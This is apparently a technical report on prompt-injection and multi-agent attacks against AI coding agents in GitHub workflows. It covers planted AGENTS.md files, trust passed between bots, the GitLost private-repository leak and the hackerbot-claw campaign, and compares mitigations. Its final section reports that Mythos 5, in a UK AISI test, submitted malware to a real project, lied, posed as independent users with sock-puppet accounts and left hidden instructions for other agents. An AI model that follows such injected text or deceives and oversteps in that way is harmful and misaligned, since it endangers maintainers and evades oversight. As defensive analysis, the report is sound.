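The consequences could have been much wider than in Google's case, because Anthropic used a similar workflow in the component's own repository. An attacker could have altered the component and reached the projects that depend on it. RyotaK, who works for the security company GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic paid him $3,800 and a $1,000 bonus for this and related problems.

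One of those related problems also involved two agents. Anthropic's example workflow let any user start a triage agent, whose token could edit issues. An attacker who obtained that token could wait for a trusted user to ask Claude for help with an issue, then change the issue before Claude read it. Claude would then read the attacker's text as part of a trusted user's request. Anthropic now has the component ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow was triggered.

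RyotaK presents these attacks as his own research, but notes that attackers had exploited variants of the misconfiguration before he published. He lists the Cline compromise as an example.

### Separate identities and narrower powers

Pillar's most specific advice is to give each agent its own identity, with only the permissions it needs, instead of attaching it to a user account with a long-lived token. It also recommends restricting each agent's tools. Finally, it says that starting a privileged agent should require a signal that untrusted text can't generate. For example, a named maintainer could have to approve each run. The three measures would have affected the attacks differently:

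| Change | First attack | Second attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public agent posts from an account that isn't a collaborator | Gemini ignores the command | The fixing agent ignores the command, but the analysis agent still holds the credentials |
| Agents have only the tools they need | Gemini can't take the token, though an outsider can still start it | The analysis agent can't run commands, but the fixing agent still has to edit code |
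| A named person approves each run | Gemini doesn't start without approval | The fixing agent doesn't start without approval, but reads the stranger's issue once it does |

Giving a public agent a separate identity is an easy way to stop it from passing as a maintainer. This works only if the privileged workflow gives the new account no special trust, and Anthropic's original check would have given special trust to any GitHub App. The agents also need separate credentials, because a new name for the analysis agent would not have helped much if its job had kept the fixing agent's keys.

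A maintainer may overlook a malicious instruction when giving approval, just as when assigning an issue to an agent. The fixing agent's tools and credentials therefore need limits even when every command comes from a real maintainer.

Google published its own advice two weeks after Pillar's report, in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), which uses the example of an agent that handles customer refunds. According to Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026), Google recommends giving each agent its own service account and having it sign every change it makes to a database. The signature shows which agent made a change and whether anyone altered it afterwards. It would not reveal a confused deputy, because an agent that a stranger has manipulated still produces a valid signature.

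The same example includes a protection that would be more useful in adk-python. A program outside the model applies fixed rules to the agent's actions, such as a limit on the size of a refund. Google could have put a similar program between its public agents and GitHub to refuse any comment containing a command for another agent. A triage agent has no need to post such commands, so the rule would barely interfere with its work, and it wouldn't depend on recognising a malicious issue. However, someone would have to update the rule whenever the project added a command, and Google added `/adk-issue-fix` within days of the first discovery. The rule would also miss instructions that one agent leaves for another in a file, as could happen in a workflow at OpenAI.

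## Two agents in one workspace in OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow

An agent can influence another agent without posting anything on GitHub, by leaving a file for it to read in a folder they share. Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, demonstrated this on a workflow that OpenAI used to find duplicate issues in its public Codex repository. He presented it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, along with flaws in agents from Anthropic and Google. According to *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026), Meged tested each agent in its default configuration against its vendor's own repository.

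### How the workflow searched for duplicates

The workflow started whenever anyone opened an issue. It had five stages:

1. A script saved the new issue and up to 1,000 recent ones as files on the runner, next to a copy of the repository.
2. In a broad search, Codex read these files and returned up to five issue numbers and a short reason, in a fixed format.
3. Another script checked the answer. It rejected anything in the wrong format, removed repeats and the new issue itself, and kept at most five matches.
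4. If no matches were left, Codex ran a fallback search, this time looking only at open issues.
5. A separate job posted any matches as a comment.

This design was more careful than Cline's. The job that ran Codex could read the repository but not change it, and only the posting job could write to issues. The script that checked Codex's answer didn't use a language model, so instructions in a stranger's text couldn't change how it worked.

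However, both searches ran in the same job and workspace, the folder that held the copy of the repository. Any file Codex created during the broad search was still there when the fallback search began.

### The file that the check never saw

In Meged's demonstration, an outsider's issue led Codex to write an `AGENTS.md` file during the broad search. Codex then loaded this file as project guidance at the start of the fallback search.

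The fallback search had to read the outsider's issue anyway, to compare it with the others. But Codex would have read the issue as material to compare, whereas it read `AGENTS.md` as instructions from the project. Tests of instruction files by Isbarov and colleagues showed that this difference matters a great deal in practice.

The format's website, *AGENTS.md*, describes this file as a "README for agents" used by more than 60,000 open-source projects. Coding agents usually have good reason to follow it, because in an ordinary project a maintainer has written the file or at least merged it. Codex trusted the file because of its name and location, which didn't show who had written it.

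The script between the two searches could not have caught the attack, because it checked Codex's answer and the attacker's instructions were in a different file. The fallback search ran only if the script found no usable matches, so rejecting the first answer started the run that loaded the attacker's file. An empty list would trigger the fallback without looking suspicious, because OpenAI's prompt told Codex to return one when it was unsure, and it is also the correct answer for any bug that nobody has reported before.

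Codex runs in a sandbox that limits which files it can change. The sandbox already protected Git's hooks, small programs that Git runs automatically at moments such as before a commit. An attacker who plants a hook can have it run later with someone else's permissions. `AGENTS.md` creates a similar risk because whoever writes it can direct the next agent, but the sandbox let Codex write it. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) attributes the flaw to the assumptions behind the list of protected paths. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) attributes it to a mistake in the rule for marking files as read-only.

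OpenAI seems to have started with a safer setup. The workflow dates from October 2025, and its commit history, preserved in *Agent IDE*, a fork of Codex, includes a note that Codex would run in read-only mode without network access. A later version added the fallback search and did not specify a mode, so the default in OpenAI's component for GitHub Actions applied. By the time Meged tested the workflow, Codex could write files.

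### How much an attacker could have gained

In the version of the workflow file with both searches, the broad search and the fallback search ran in the same job, with the same permissions and the same key to OpenAI's models. That version doesn't support Witts's description of the fallback search as the more privileged of the two. An attacker who controlled the broad search could already have falsified the list of duplicates, so also controlling the fallback search would have added little.

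The most likely harm was therefore a misleading comment. The workflow asked people to close their issue if it was a duplicate, so a false match could have led someone to close a report of a real bug. In principle, an attacker could have caused false matches for other people's reports, because Codex also had access to the text of up to 1,000 earlier issues, many of them written by strangers.

*Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) lists credential theft among the risks Meged demonstrated for Anthropic and Google, but only "persistent prompt injection" for OpenAI. The planted file lasted only from one search to the next. GitHub then discarded the runner, and the job had no permission to save the file in the repository. Underhill gives a severity score for Google's flaw and a catalogue number for one of Anthropic's, but neither for OpenAI's.

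No published account gives a success rate. The attack also required Codex to follow instructions in an issue during the broad search, which current models often refuse to do.

The same arrangement would be much more dangerous if the later agent could do more. Suppose the date library's maintainer has a triage agent read each new issue and return the label "bug" or "question". A script checks the label, and if it is "bug", a coding agent starts in the same workspace with a token that can push code. The script would guarantee only that the label was one of two harmless words. A stranger could still persuade the triage agent to write a file in the workspace that the coding agent then follows.

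According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. That count covers all three vendors' tools, so it doesn't show how many projects run two agents in one workspace.

### Declared channels and side effects

A designer who connects two agents usually decides what one should pass to the other, such as a label or a list of issue numbers. This is the declared channel, and the natural place to put a check. But an agent that can write files or run commands may also change a setting, install a package or leave notes in a folder. Any of these side effects becomes an unplanned channel if the next agent reads or relies on it.

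No filter on Codex's answers would have stopped the attack on OpenAI's workflow. At Cline, the triage agent was supposed to reply to issues, but the attack reached the release workflow through the cache. In Google's adk-python, however, the public agent passed the command on in a comment, its declared output, so a filter on its comments could have stopped the attack.

An agent can also affect what happens outside its sandbox through side effects. Pillar Security's researchers found flaws in Gemini CLI, Codex, Cursor and Antigravity that allowed this. The agent only had to create a file inside the sandbox that a trusted program outside it would later run or load.

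An honest mistake can spread in the same way. Suppose an agent investigating the crash on 29 February writes a note in the workspace blaming the leap-year check, but answers that it isn't sure. A script discards the answer and starts another agent to get a fresh opinion. This agent finds the note and confidently blames the leap-year check. The maintainer sees one uncertain answer and one confident one, and may assume that the second agent found the cause independently. OpenAI's fallback search was also meant to be a fresh attempt, but it could lose that independence whenever the broad search left something in the workspace.

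Such mistakes are hard to trace afterwards because a file left in a temporary workspace disappears with the runner, and the maintainer may have only the final answer to examine. A bad comment or committed file, by contrast, stays on GitHub, where people can find it.

### Why separating the runs worked

OpenAI moved the two searches into separate jobs, each with its own copy of the repository, and made Codex's environment read-only. For automated jobs, OpenAI's documentation recommends a similar mode in which Codex can read files but not edit them, and never asks for approval.

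With separate jobs, the fallback search starts on a new machine, so any `AGENTS.md` file it finds there came from the repository. The broad search can still pass on its answer, which a script can check, but it has almost no other way to affect the fallback search.

The table compares this repair with measures that would have left both searches in one workspace:

| Measure | Stops a planted `AGENTS.md` | Stops other files left for the next run | Stops a false but well-formed answer |
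| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check the first answer more strictly | No | No | Sometimes |
| Protect `AGENTS.md` by name | Yes | No | No |
| Make the workspace read-only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Use separate jobs with fresh copies | Yes | Yes | No |

A filter on incoming issues might have blocked Meged's text, but not a reworded version. Running the two agents in separate jobs works whatever the wording, because the second job never receives the file.

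Protecting particular files is more reliable than filtering text, but someone has to know which files matter. Debian's *CVE-2026-47751* describes a related flaw in Anthropic's component for GitHub Actions. The component loaded a settings file for tool servers from an outsider's pull request, which could let the outsider run code on the runner. Since version 1.0.74, it has restored Claude's settings files from a trusted source. This is a sensible fix for an agent that has to read the pull request's code, but Anthropic has to extend it whenever Claude starts loading another kind of file.

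Jobs isolated on separate machines can still share a cache, as Cline's did. A coding agent that must edit files cannot work in a read-only environment, so its project would have to rely on separate machines and pass along only the changes it wanted to keep. The project would then need to check those changes, since they could include an `AGENTS.md` file.

OpenAI's fix for its own repository also doesn't protect other people's workflows. Underhill reports that OpenAI now documents `AGENTS.md` as an untrusted input, but that organisations running Codex several times in one workflow may still be exposed. Accounts of the talk differ on whether OpenAI also added the file to the sandbox's protected list. A maintainer with such a workflow would be safer separating the runs than relying on that list.

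### Meged's findings on Claude Code and Gemini CLI

Meged's attacks on the other two vendors' agents did expose credentials. He found three flaws in Anthropic's component for running Claude Code, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. The first let an attacker use a malicious issue to run code on the runner despite 23 safety checks, and the later ones let an attacker read secrets and leak them through features that Claude could use without approval. Gemini CLI did not enforce the operator's limits on commands when it ran them, and the agent could still reach credentials hidden from it, as Copilot could in the Comment and Control attack described in Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. An attacker could have used the credentials to change Gemini CLI's own repository. Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity, and changed which material Gemini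 CLI trusts when it runs without a person present. Witts and Mynavi News both report that the vendors have fixed the flaws, and neither mentions any attacker having used them.

Meged told Help Net Security that the flaws had a common cause. One part of the software classified something as safe, and a later part relied on that classification where it no longer held. A command that only reads a file may be harmless until another component publishes the file's contents. He wants software to check safety again when it uses the result.

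He also argues that paying researchers for each bug encourages vendors to treat related flaws as separate ones. Anthropic paid him every time, and he calls its fixes neither inadequate nor lazy, but he learned from each one where to look next. The comparison with OpenAI is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI could separate two searches that didn't need to share a folder. Claude has to read a stranger's issue and act on it in a single run, so Anthropic had no equally simple place to divide the work.

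Meged advises teams to trace everything an agent can influence to the later stages that use it, particularly stages with different privileges. A team that compared only permissions in OpenAI's workflow could have missed the problem, because both searches apparently had the same ones. The team would have found it by asking another of Meged's questions, whether any later stage loads the agent's output as configuration.

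## GitHub's Agentic Workflows and the leak of private code

OpenAI fixed its duplicate search by putting two agent runs in separate jobs. GitHub built its Agentic Workflows product around the same kind of separation. It lets a team run a coding agent whenever something happens in a repository, and by default the agent's job cannot change anything on GitHub. GitHub (2026) released it as a public preview on 11 June. Less than a month later, the security company Noma Security showed how a public issue could get one of these agents to publish the contents of a private repository.

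### From a Markdown file to a comment

A maintainer writes the workflow in ordinary language, in a Markdown file with some settings at the top. For the date library, the file might tell an agent to read each new issue, add a label and post a short reply. GitHub's compiler turns the file into a normal Actions workflow and, in strict mode, doesn't let the agent's job have write permissions. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the design assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't and will misuse the channels it has.

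GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages of a run:

1. A job checks whether the event may start the agent.
2. Another job cleans the text of the issue or comment. It disables mentions of users, turns HTML tags into plain text, removes links to unapproved sites and shortens very long posts.
3. The agent runs in a container behind a firewall. It can read from GitHub through the tool server, but it can only propose changes, which the system saves in a file.
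4. A second agent, the detection agent, examines the proposals for leaked credentials, malicious code and breaches of policy.
5. Separate jobs carry out the proposals that pass, each with only the permission it needs.

GitHub calls the system for handling proposed changes "safe outputs". The maintainer lists which kinds of changes the agent may propose and how many of each, for instance one comment or at most three pull requests. Fixed filters remove credentials and unwanted links from the text.

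The agent never sees an access token. A gateway between the agent and its tools holds the GitHub credentials, and a proxy holds the model's API key. This improves on the products in the Comment and Control attacks, where the agent could reach the credentials. But the agent can still ask the gateway for anything the token grants permission to read.

According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent can by default read the repository it works in and all public ones. To read other private repositories, it needs extra credentials, such as a personal access token that covers them.

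The gateway also filters the text an agent reads according to how much the project trusts the person who wrote it. GitHub calls this integrity filtering, and it replaced automatic lockdown mode, according to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026). In public repositories, the default level, "approved", allows text written by owners, members and collaborators and blocks text written by most others. Private repositories have no filter by default.

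### A malicious issue and two agents

Suppose the date library has two of these workflows, one that triages issues and one that fixes bugs. A stranger posts an issue that describes a real crash and also asks for an important safety check to be removed. The table shows what each layer would do, according to GitHub's documentation.

| Layer | Triage agent, reading the issue | Fixing agent, reading what the triage agent wrote |
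| --- | --- | --- |
| Check on who may start the run | Can skip issues from strangers, at the cost of not triaging them | Passes if a trusted account starts the run |
| Cleaning the text | Leaves ordinary sentences alone | Leaves ordinary sentences alone |
| Integrity filter | Withholds the issue if the agent fetches it under the default setting | Can pass the text because of the account that posted it |
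| Container and firewall | Protect credentials and block unapproved sites | The same |
| Detection agent | May recognise the instruction | May see only an ordinary-looking change |
| Safe outputs | Allow a label and a comment | Allow a pull request |

The safe outputs would keep the triage agent from changing code, but it could still write a comment that recommends removing the check. If the fixing agent then proposed that change, its pull request would also be a permitted write, and the project would depend on the detection agent or the person who merges to catch it.

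Integrity filtering is weakest when one agent passes work to another. GitHub treats text from trusted platform bots and pull requests from a branch in the repository itself as approved. These rules make sense for ordinary automation, but an agent that has read a stranger's issue can produce either kind of content. The next agent's filter would then treat the stranger's idea as coming from the project.

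Labels could have the same effect. A maintainer can choose labels that promote an issue to approved, so that agents may read it once a person has checked it. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, gives "triaged" as an example. But under the documented rule, the label promotes the issue no matter who added it. If the triage agent is allowed to add "triaged", it can let the fixing agent read the stranger's issue before any person has read it. The system also has optional emoji endorsements, and for those it does check the standing of the person who gave them.

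The first agent's filter may also have a gap. It checks what an agent fetches through its tools, but a workflow can put the cleaned text of a new issue directly into the prompt, and that text apparently doesn't go through the gateway.

### When one workflow starts another agent

Because a comment posted with the built-in token doesn't start a workflow, the fixing agent by default reads the triage agent's comment only once something else has started it. The maintainer can change that in several ways:

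- The maintainer can allow a safe output that starts another workflow. GitHub limits this to one start per run by default.
- The maintainer can allow an output that assigns an agent to an issue or pull request. GitHub uses a separate token for this, which the maintainer has to supply.
- The maintainer can have the job that posts the comment use a personal token, which isn't subject to that limit.

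In GitHub's own repository for the product, agents trigger each other in everyday work. Copilot wrote a pull request there in July (GitHub's *feat*, 2026), and Copilot's review agent left six comments on it. An automated workflow called PR Sous Chef then commented, asking Copilot to deal with any remaining feedback and rerun the checks. Copilot replied that it had addressed all the review threads.

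PR Sous Chef posted through the account gh-aw-bot. GitHub labels this account a collaborator, as it did adk-bot in Google's repository. Nobody attacked this pull request, and the exchange seems to have improved the code. A person also gave Copilot instructions and merged the result, and further agent workflows were waiting for human approval. But an outsider who could influence PR Sous Chef's comments might be able to give Copilot instructions through a trusted account.

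The same discussion contains a warning that the detection step had failed to produce a result for another workflow's output. That workflow was in "warn" mode, so the system opened its pull request anyway and requested manual review. This mode blocks fewer runs, but the detection agent can no longer stop a bad change by itself.

### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi of Noma Security published a demonstration called *GitLost*. It describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow's agent read the issue's title and body, could reply with a comment, and had read access to other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

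The issue looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. Among other things, it asked about the README file in a private repository. The agent fetched that file and one from the public repository, and the workflow posted the contents of both in a comment that anyone could read. Levi published the run and the issue, which were both in a test repository. The private repository seems to have been a test repository too.

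The agent wrongly treated a question in an issue as a request from someone entitled to the answer. The person who set up the workflow had made an earlier mistake by giving an agent that replies to the public a credential for private repositories. Under GitHub's defaults, the agent could not have read the private file.

A second default made that mistake worse. Once a maintainer supplies a broader token, the agent may read every repository the token covers, unless the maintainer narrows the setting that limits its access. A team might add the token to let the agent read one private repository and expose many others.

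Levi told The Register that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait, according to The Next Web's *GitLost*. Waiting is enough only if something then starts the agent. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while mcp.directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. When people assign issues by hand, someone might notice a strange request, though this one was designed to look normal. Levi found that the attack also worked with other triggers.

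It is also unclear how the issue got past the integrity filter. The workflow may have put the issue straight into the prompt or used a lower trust level. Levi may also have posted the issue from an account that the repository trusted. In that case, the demonstration would be weaker evidence of what a stranger could do, as with the *GitInject* attack that worked only from the owner's account.

### Why the screening let the comment through

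Levi tried variations of the request until the model answered in a different form instead of refusing. He gives no success rate, so we don't know how often the attack would work. But an attacker can post many issues and needs only one to succeed.

Little about the leak would have triggered the other security layers. The agent proposed a comment, which the workflow allowed. The text went to GitHub, which the firewall has to permit. The credential filters found no credentials, since a README usually contains ordinary prose.

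The detection agent could in principle have recognised the leak. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes it as looking for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code, and it normally runs whenever a workflow has safe outputs. However, it receives only saved material from the run and cannot access the repositories, so it may have had no reliable way to tell that one of the two README files was private. It also uses the same AI engine as the first agent and receives the original prompt, so the attacker's text may influence it too.

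GitHub knew about this kind of attack. On the product's home page, GitHub explains how its layers deal with Willison's three conditions for data theft, which both the workflow in GitLost and the agent in the Invariant Labs demonstration met. But GitHub defines private data there as "secrets and credentials". Keeping those away from the agent does not protect private source code or documents that the agent has permission to read.

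In GitLost, the limits on writing worked as designed and kept the agent from changing the repository, but the agent published the file in one permitted comment. A limit of one comment per run would not have helped, because a single comment can hold a lot of code.

### GitHub's response

Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. According to The Next Web, GitHub did not respond to The Register's questions and had not added Noma's proposed documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* on 7 September that nobody had reported a confirmed real-world use of the attack.

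GitHub was nevertheless adding default limits on moving data from private to public places, which are directly relevant to the leak. The pull request that Copilot and PR Sous Chef worked on, merged six days after Levi's post, let maintainers opt out of these limits. One limit apparently restricts the agent to public repositories, and another checks whether the agent is writing to a public place. Strict mode doesn't allow a complete opt-out, but a team can still exempt particular tool servers from the second limit.

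The pull request's description doesn't mention GitLost, and GitHub had already promised controls based on repository visibility in March, so the timing doesn't show that Levi's report prompted the change. If the limits work as described, they should stop the attack he demonstrated. The Next Web's claim that the flaw "has no code fix" is therefore too strong, because ordinary software can block the model from reading the private file, even though nobody can patch the model so that it never follows instructions in a malicious issue.

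### Narrower reading, approval and tracking

IT Magazine's *GitLost* lists Noma's advice, which includes cutting an agent's permissions to the minimum and restricting what it may post in public. For most triage agents, cutting permissions is the obvious first step. The date library's agent can label issues without access to any private repository. A GitHub setting limits reading to the current repository, and a narrower token would give the same protection even if someone later changed that setting.

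Restricting access hinders teams that want agents to work across repositories. GitHub's announcement of the preview quotes a customer, Carvana, that values this ability. Such a team could still give cross-repository access to a workflow that only its own members can start, and withhold it from the workflow that answers strangers.

A person could approve the agent's work before it reads the issue or before it posts the reply. Approval before posting works better against GitLost because the reviewer sees the private text. The reviewer still has to realise that it is private, which may be hard in a large organisation. The feature GitHub released on 23 July would not have provided this check because, according to *Agent approvals improve workflow control, not security boundaries* (2026), it covers labels, fields, issue types, closing and assignees, but not comments. GitHub's system also has a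 preview mode that shows every proposed write without carrying any out, which is useful for testing a workflow but impractical for running a busy one.

Tracking where text came from could let an agent do more without relying on the agent's judgement. GitHub Next bases its approach on decentralised information flow control, in which software attaches two kinds of label to data and agents. Integrity labels record how far to trust something, and secrecy labels record which private sources it came from.

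To protect secrecy, an agent may write to a place only if the place's secrecy labels include all of the agent's. Suppose an agent may read the date library's private application, and so carries the label "application". A public comment has no secrecy labels, so the software blocks the agent from posting one, without having to check what the comment contains or whether the issue was malicious.

When GitHub Next published its explanation, the product recorded secrecy labels but did not enforce them. The group acknowledged that integrity filtering "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The limits added in July seem to be a partial step towards enforcement. Strict enforcement would also block harmless replies. For example, an agent allowed to read the private application could not post a public comment about leap years, even if it had never opened the application.

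Integrity labels could protect the handover between agents if they stayed with the text instead of depending on which account posted it. Under the method's own rule for writing, an agent that accepts strangers' text should not be able to produce text with a higher trust level. The triage agent's comment would then count as a stranger's, and the fixing agent's filter would withhold it until a person approved it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* already assigns each run a trust level, records which run created a post, and keeps agents' saved notes in separate branches for different levels. Checking that record when the next agent reads a comment would close the gap created by trusting bot accounts.

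## Agents that open harmful or unauthorised pull requests themselves

In the cases so far, people wrote the malicious text that agents read, but agents can also post such text themselves. In late February 2026, an account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the workflows of well-known open-source projects, mostly by opening pull requests. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations. In July, during a British government test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malware into a real project. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had violated its instructions by opening a public pull request.

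### hackerbot-claw's targets

OpenSSF (2026), a foundation for open-source security, warned on 1 March that the campaign had already compromised several prominent projects. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, lists seven targets. Sharma co-founded StepSecurity, which sells protection against such attacks, but Datadog, one of the victims, has also published its own account. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper confirm that the attacker ran code in one of the company's repositories.

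| Repository | Outside input that the workflow used | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| avelino/awesome-go | Code in the pull request | Code ran, and the attacker took a token that could change the repository |
| project-akri/akri | A script in the pull request | Code ran |
| aquasecurity/trivy | Code in the pull request | The attacker took over the repository |
| DataDog/datadog-iac-scanner | File names | Code ran, and the attacker pushed a harmless commit to a new branch |
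| microsoft/ai-discovery-agent | The branch name | Code probably ran |
| RustPython/RustPython | The branch name | The injected command started but failed |
| ambient-code/platform | An instruction file | Claude refused to follow it |

Sharma's report gives the number of compromised targets as four, five and six in different places, and InfoQ (2026) reports five. Four are now certain. The totals probably differ because some cases are doubtful, such as Microsoft's, where the main evidence is that a step took over two minutes instead of milliseconds. GitHub has since removed the account.

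Six of these attacks would have worked the same way on a project without any AI, because the workflows ran a stranger's code or put a stranger's text into a shell command.

The worst damage was at Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security. A workflow in its repository ran code from outside pull requests and had access to a powerful personal access token. The attacker used the token to delete years of releases, make the repository private and put an empty one in its place.

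The attacker also published altered versions of Trivy's VS Code extension. The extension started any of five coding agents it could find on a developer's machine, with their approval prompts turned off, and instructed them to collect the developer's credentials. This would have looked to the agents like a request from their user. One version was supposed to upload the results to public repositories. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) found no such repositories, though the data could have left by another route.

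Robert (2026), in *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, relays the timeline from the Trivy maintainers' audit logs. Someone was already misusing the token about 15 hours before hackerbot-claw opened its pull request, and the releases disappeared only on 1 March. Cohen, who works for Pillar Security, describes the takeover as 45 minutes' work on 28 February, which the logs don't support. Another account had opened a pull request at the start of 27 February. GitHub has deleted both accounts, and the maintainers suspect that the same person controlled them.

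As at Cline, the response missed a credential. According to Aqua Security's *Update* (2026), the team replaced its credentials on 1 March, but some old ones still worked. On 19 March, an attacker used this access to publish a malicious version of Trivy itself. GitGuardian (2026) treats hackerbot-claw's theft as the start of that attack. But a comment in the March malware credits TeamPCP, a group known for ransomware and data theft, so it isn't clear whether the same people were behind the theft and the March attack.

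### How much the agent did by itself

Sharma calls hackerbot-claw an autonomous bot, largely because its profile described it as one. Cohen studied the account's activity and concluded that a person was using a language model to carry out the attacks.

Some of the activity was too fast for a person to have typed it. In one case, the account pushed changes 11 seconds after copying a repository. But someone had also started the profile page's automation by hand ten times, in four sessions that resemble a person's working hours. Shortly after the Trivy attack, that automation began updating the page much less often, which Cohen reads as an attempt to attract less attention.

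The speed is weak evidence that an AI was in charge, since an ordinary script can push prepared changes just as quickly. Eleven minutes after its code first ran at awesome-go, the account also adapted to the results by sending a new version that stole the access token. A model could have decided to do that, but so could a person.

Most likely, a person chose to attack these projects and software carried out most of the attack. The software probably included a language model, though the claim that it was Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the attacker's own profile. Nobody outside the operation knows how many of the decisions the model made.

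### Claude's refusals

hackerbot-claw's pull request to ambient-code/platform targeted an AI reviewer. The project's workflow fetched the outsider's version of the repository, including its `CLAUDE.md` file, and told Claude to read that file as the project's main instructions. The attacker had replaced the file with instructions to alter the README, commit the change and post a false approval.

In its review, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused and warned the maintainers about the file. Twelve minutes later, the attacker tried again with a version disguised as ordinary review guidelines. Claude refused that too, in a review that took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

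The account also posted two issues aimed at a triage agent in Datadog's main repository. In one, it asked the agent, also Claude, to put a label on every open issue. In the other, it asked the agent to change the file that determines who must review which code. The issues mentioned some of the defensive instructions Datadog had given the agent, so the attacker had apparently read them. Claude recognised both issues as attacks and did not carry out either request.

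That makes four refusals in four real attempts. The two at ambient-code are more encouraging because attacks through instruction files were so successful in the *GitInject* tests. But hackerbot-claw's requests were blatant. Code reviewers don't normally edit the README, and a triage agent has no reason to relabel every issue. The *GitInject* file that hid a flaw from Claude's review was much more like something a real project might write.

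Four attempts are also too few to show that an attacker would keep failing. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6.

At ambient-code, Claude's tools let it read pull requests, list issues and post comments, but not change files or commit anything. It therefore couldn't have altered the README even if it had obeyed the attacker, although Sharma writes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held. The refusal mattered most because Claude could have posted the false approval. A maintainer who saw it might have merged the malicious instruction file, which every later Claude session in the project would then have loaded.

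### A correct alarm that came too late

Datadog also uses a review agent, BewAIre, to look for malicious changes in its pull requests. On 27 February it correctly flagged hackerbot-claw's first pull request to datadog-iac-scanner, 33 seconds after the attacker opened it. By then, the workflow had run the attacker's command.

That first command failed, but the attacker opened a second pull request eighteen minutes after the first, and its command worked. Two minutes later, the attacker pushed a commit. Datadog had an accurate warning before any of this, but the vulnerable workflow didn't wait for BewAIre's verdict or for a person to respond to it. Datadog merged a fix about eleven hours after the first pull request.

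Fixed rules contained the damage. The workflow's token gave write access to the code, but Datadog requires a pull request for any change to its projects' main branches, doesn't let workflows create or approve pull requests, and restricts who can change release tags. The attacker could therefore add a branch but couldn't alter the code that people use. Hamsen and colleagues say that no critical secrets were at risk.

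### Mythos 5 and a real maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. From 25 to 28 July 2026, it gave agents security challenges on two simulated networks, in 122 runs across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had open access to the internet and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The models are not available to the public in this configuration.

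In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Some agents found and reused accounts that agents in other runs had set up, so nine in 43 is not a reliable rate. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

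The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, Mythos 5 searched the internet for terms from the simulated network and found two developers unconnected to it. The agent wrongly concluded that the simulated network would install the next release of their software. It then opened a pull request that fixed a bug and contained malware.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) names the project as myNetwork and cites a Reuters interview with Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas. Demir publicly warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent user who had checked the code. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the model's reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second account's comment so that the two accounts would not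 look coordinated. The agent also sent the maintainers emails and files under invented names.

Demir didn't know he was arguing with an AI, and he began to doubt his own conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help examine it and confirmed it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

The agent also left text for other agents. In an issue on another of the developer's projects, it hid instructions for Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to download and run a script. It posted a fake bot message, meant for the next agent, that described its pull request as approved and awaiting merge. AISI does not report that any agent outside the test acted on either. The fake message might have been enough to get the pull request merged in a project that lets an agent merge approved changes.

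Other automated systems did act on what the agents posted. In another run, Mythos 5 put malicious package files where Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies, would process them. The code ran in at least 53 of Dependabot's containers, and AISI found no sign that it escaped them. The same run exposed an access token, which agents in separate runs found and used to take over the account. They then used a shared repository as a message board. When GitHub suspended the account, Mythos 5 appealed while pretending to be a person.

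AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence at a very hard task, which a mistake in the prompt had made harder. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the prompt ruled out the intended way into the network. But agents sometimes went beyond the task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it properly. AISI's evidence is mixed on whether Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. It may have believed for part of the run that it was deceiving characters in an exercise.

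Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets, since they had open internet access and no cyber filters. Those conditions are a better explanation of how Mythos 5 could reach a real maintainer than of why it lied to one. AISI had thought that models with alignment training might not need to be told explicitly not to behave this way.

AISI discovered the activity when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour. It had no monitoring that could have blocked the pull request or the false identities as they appeared, and it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding.

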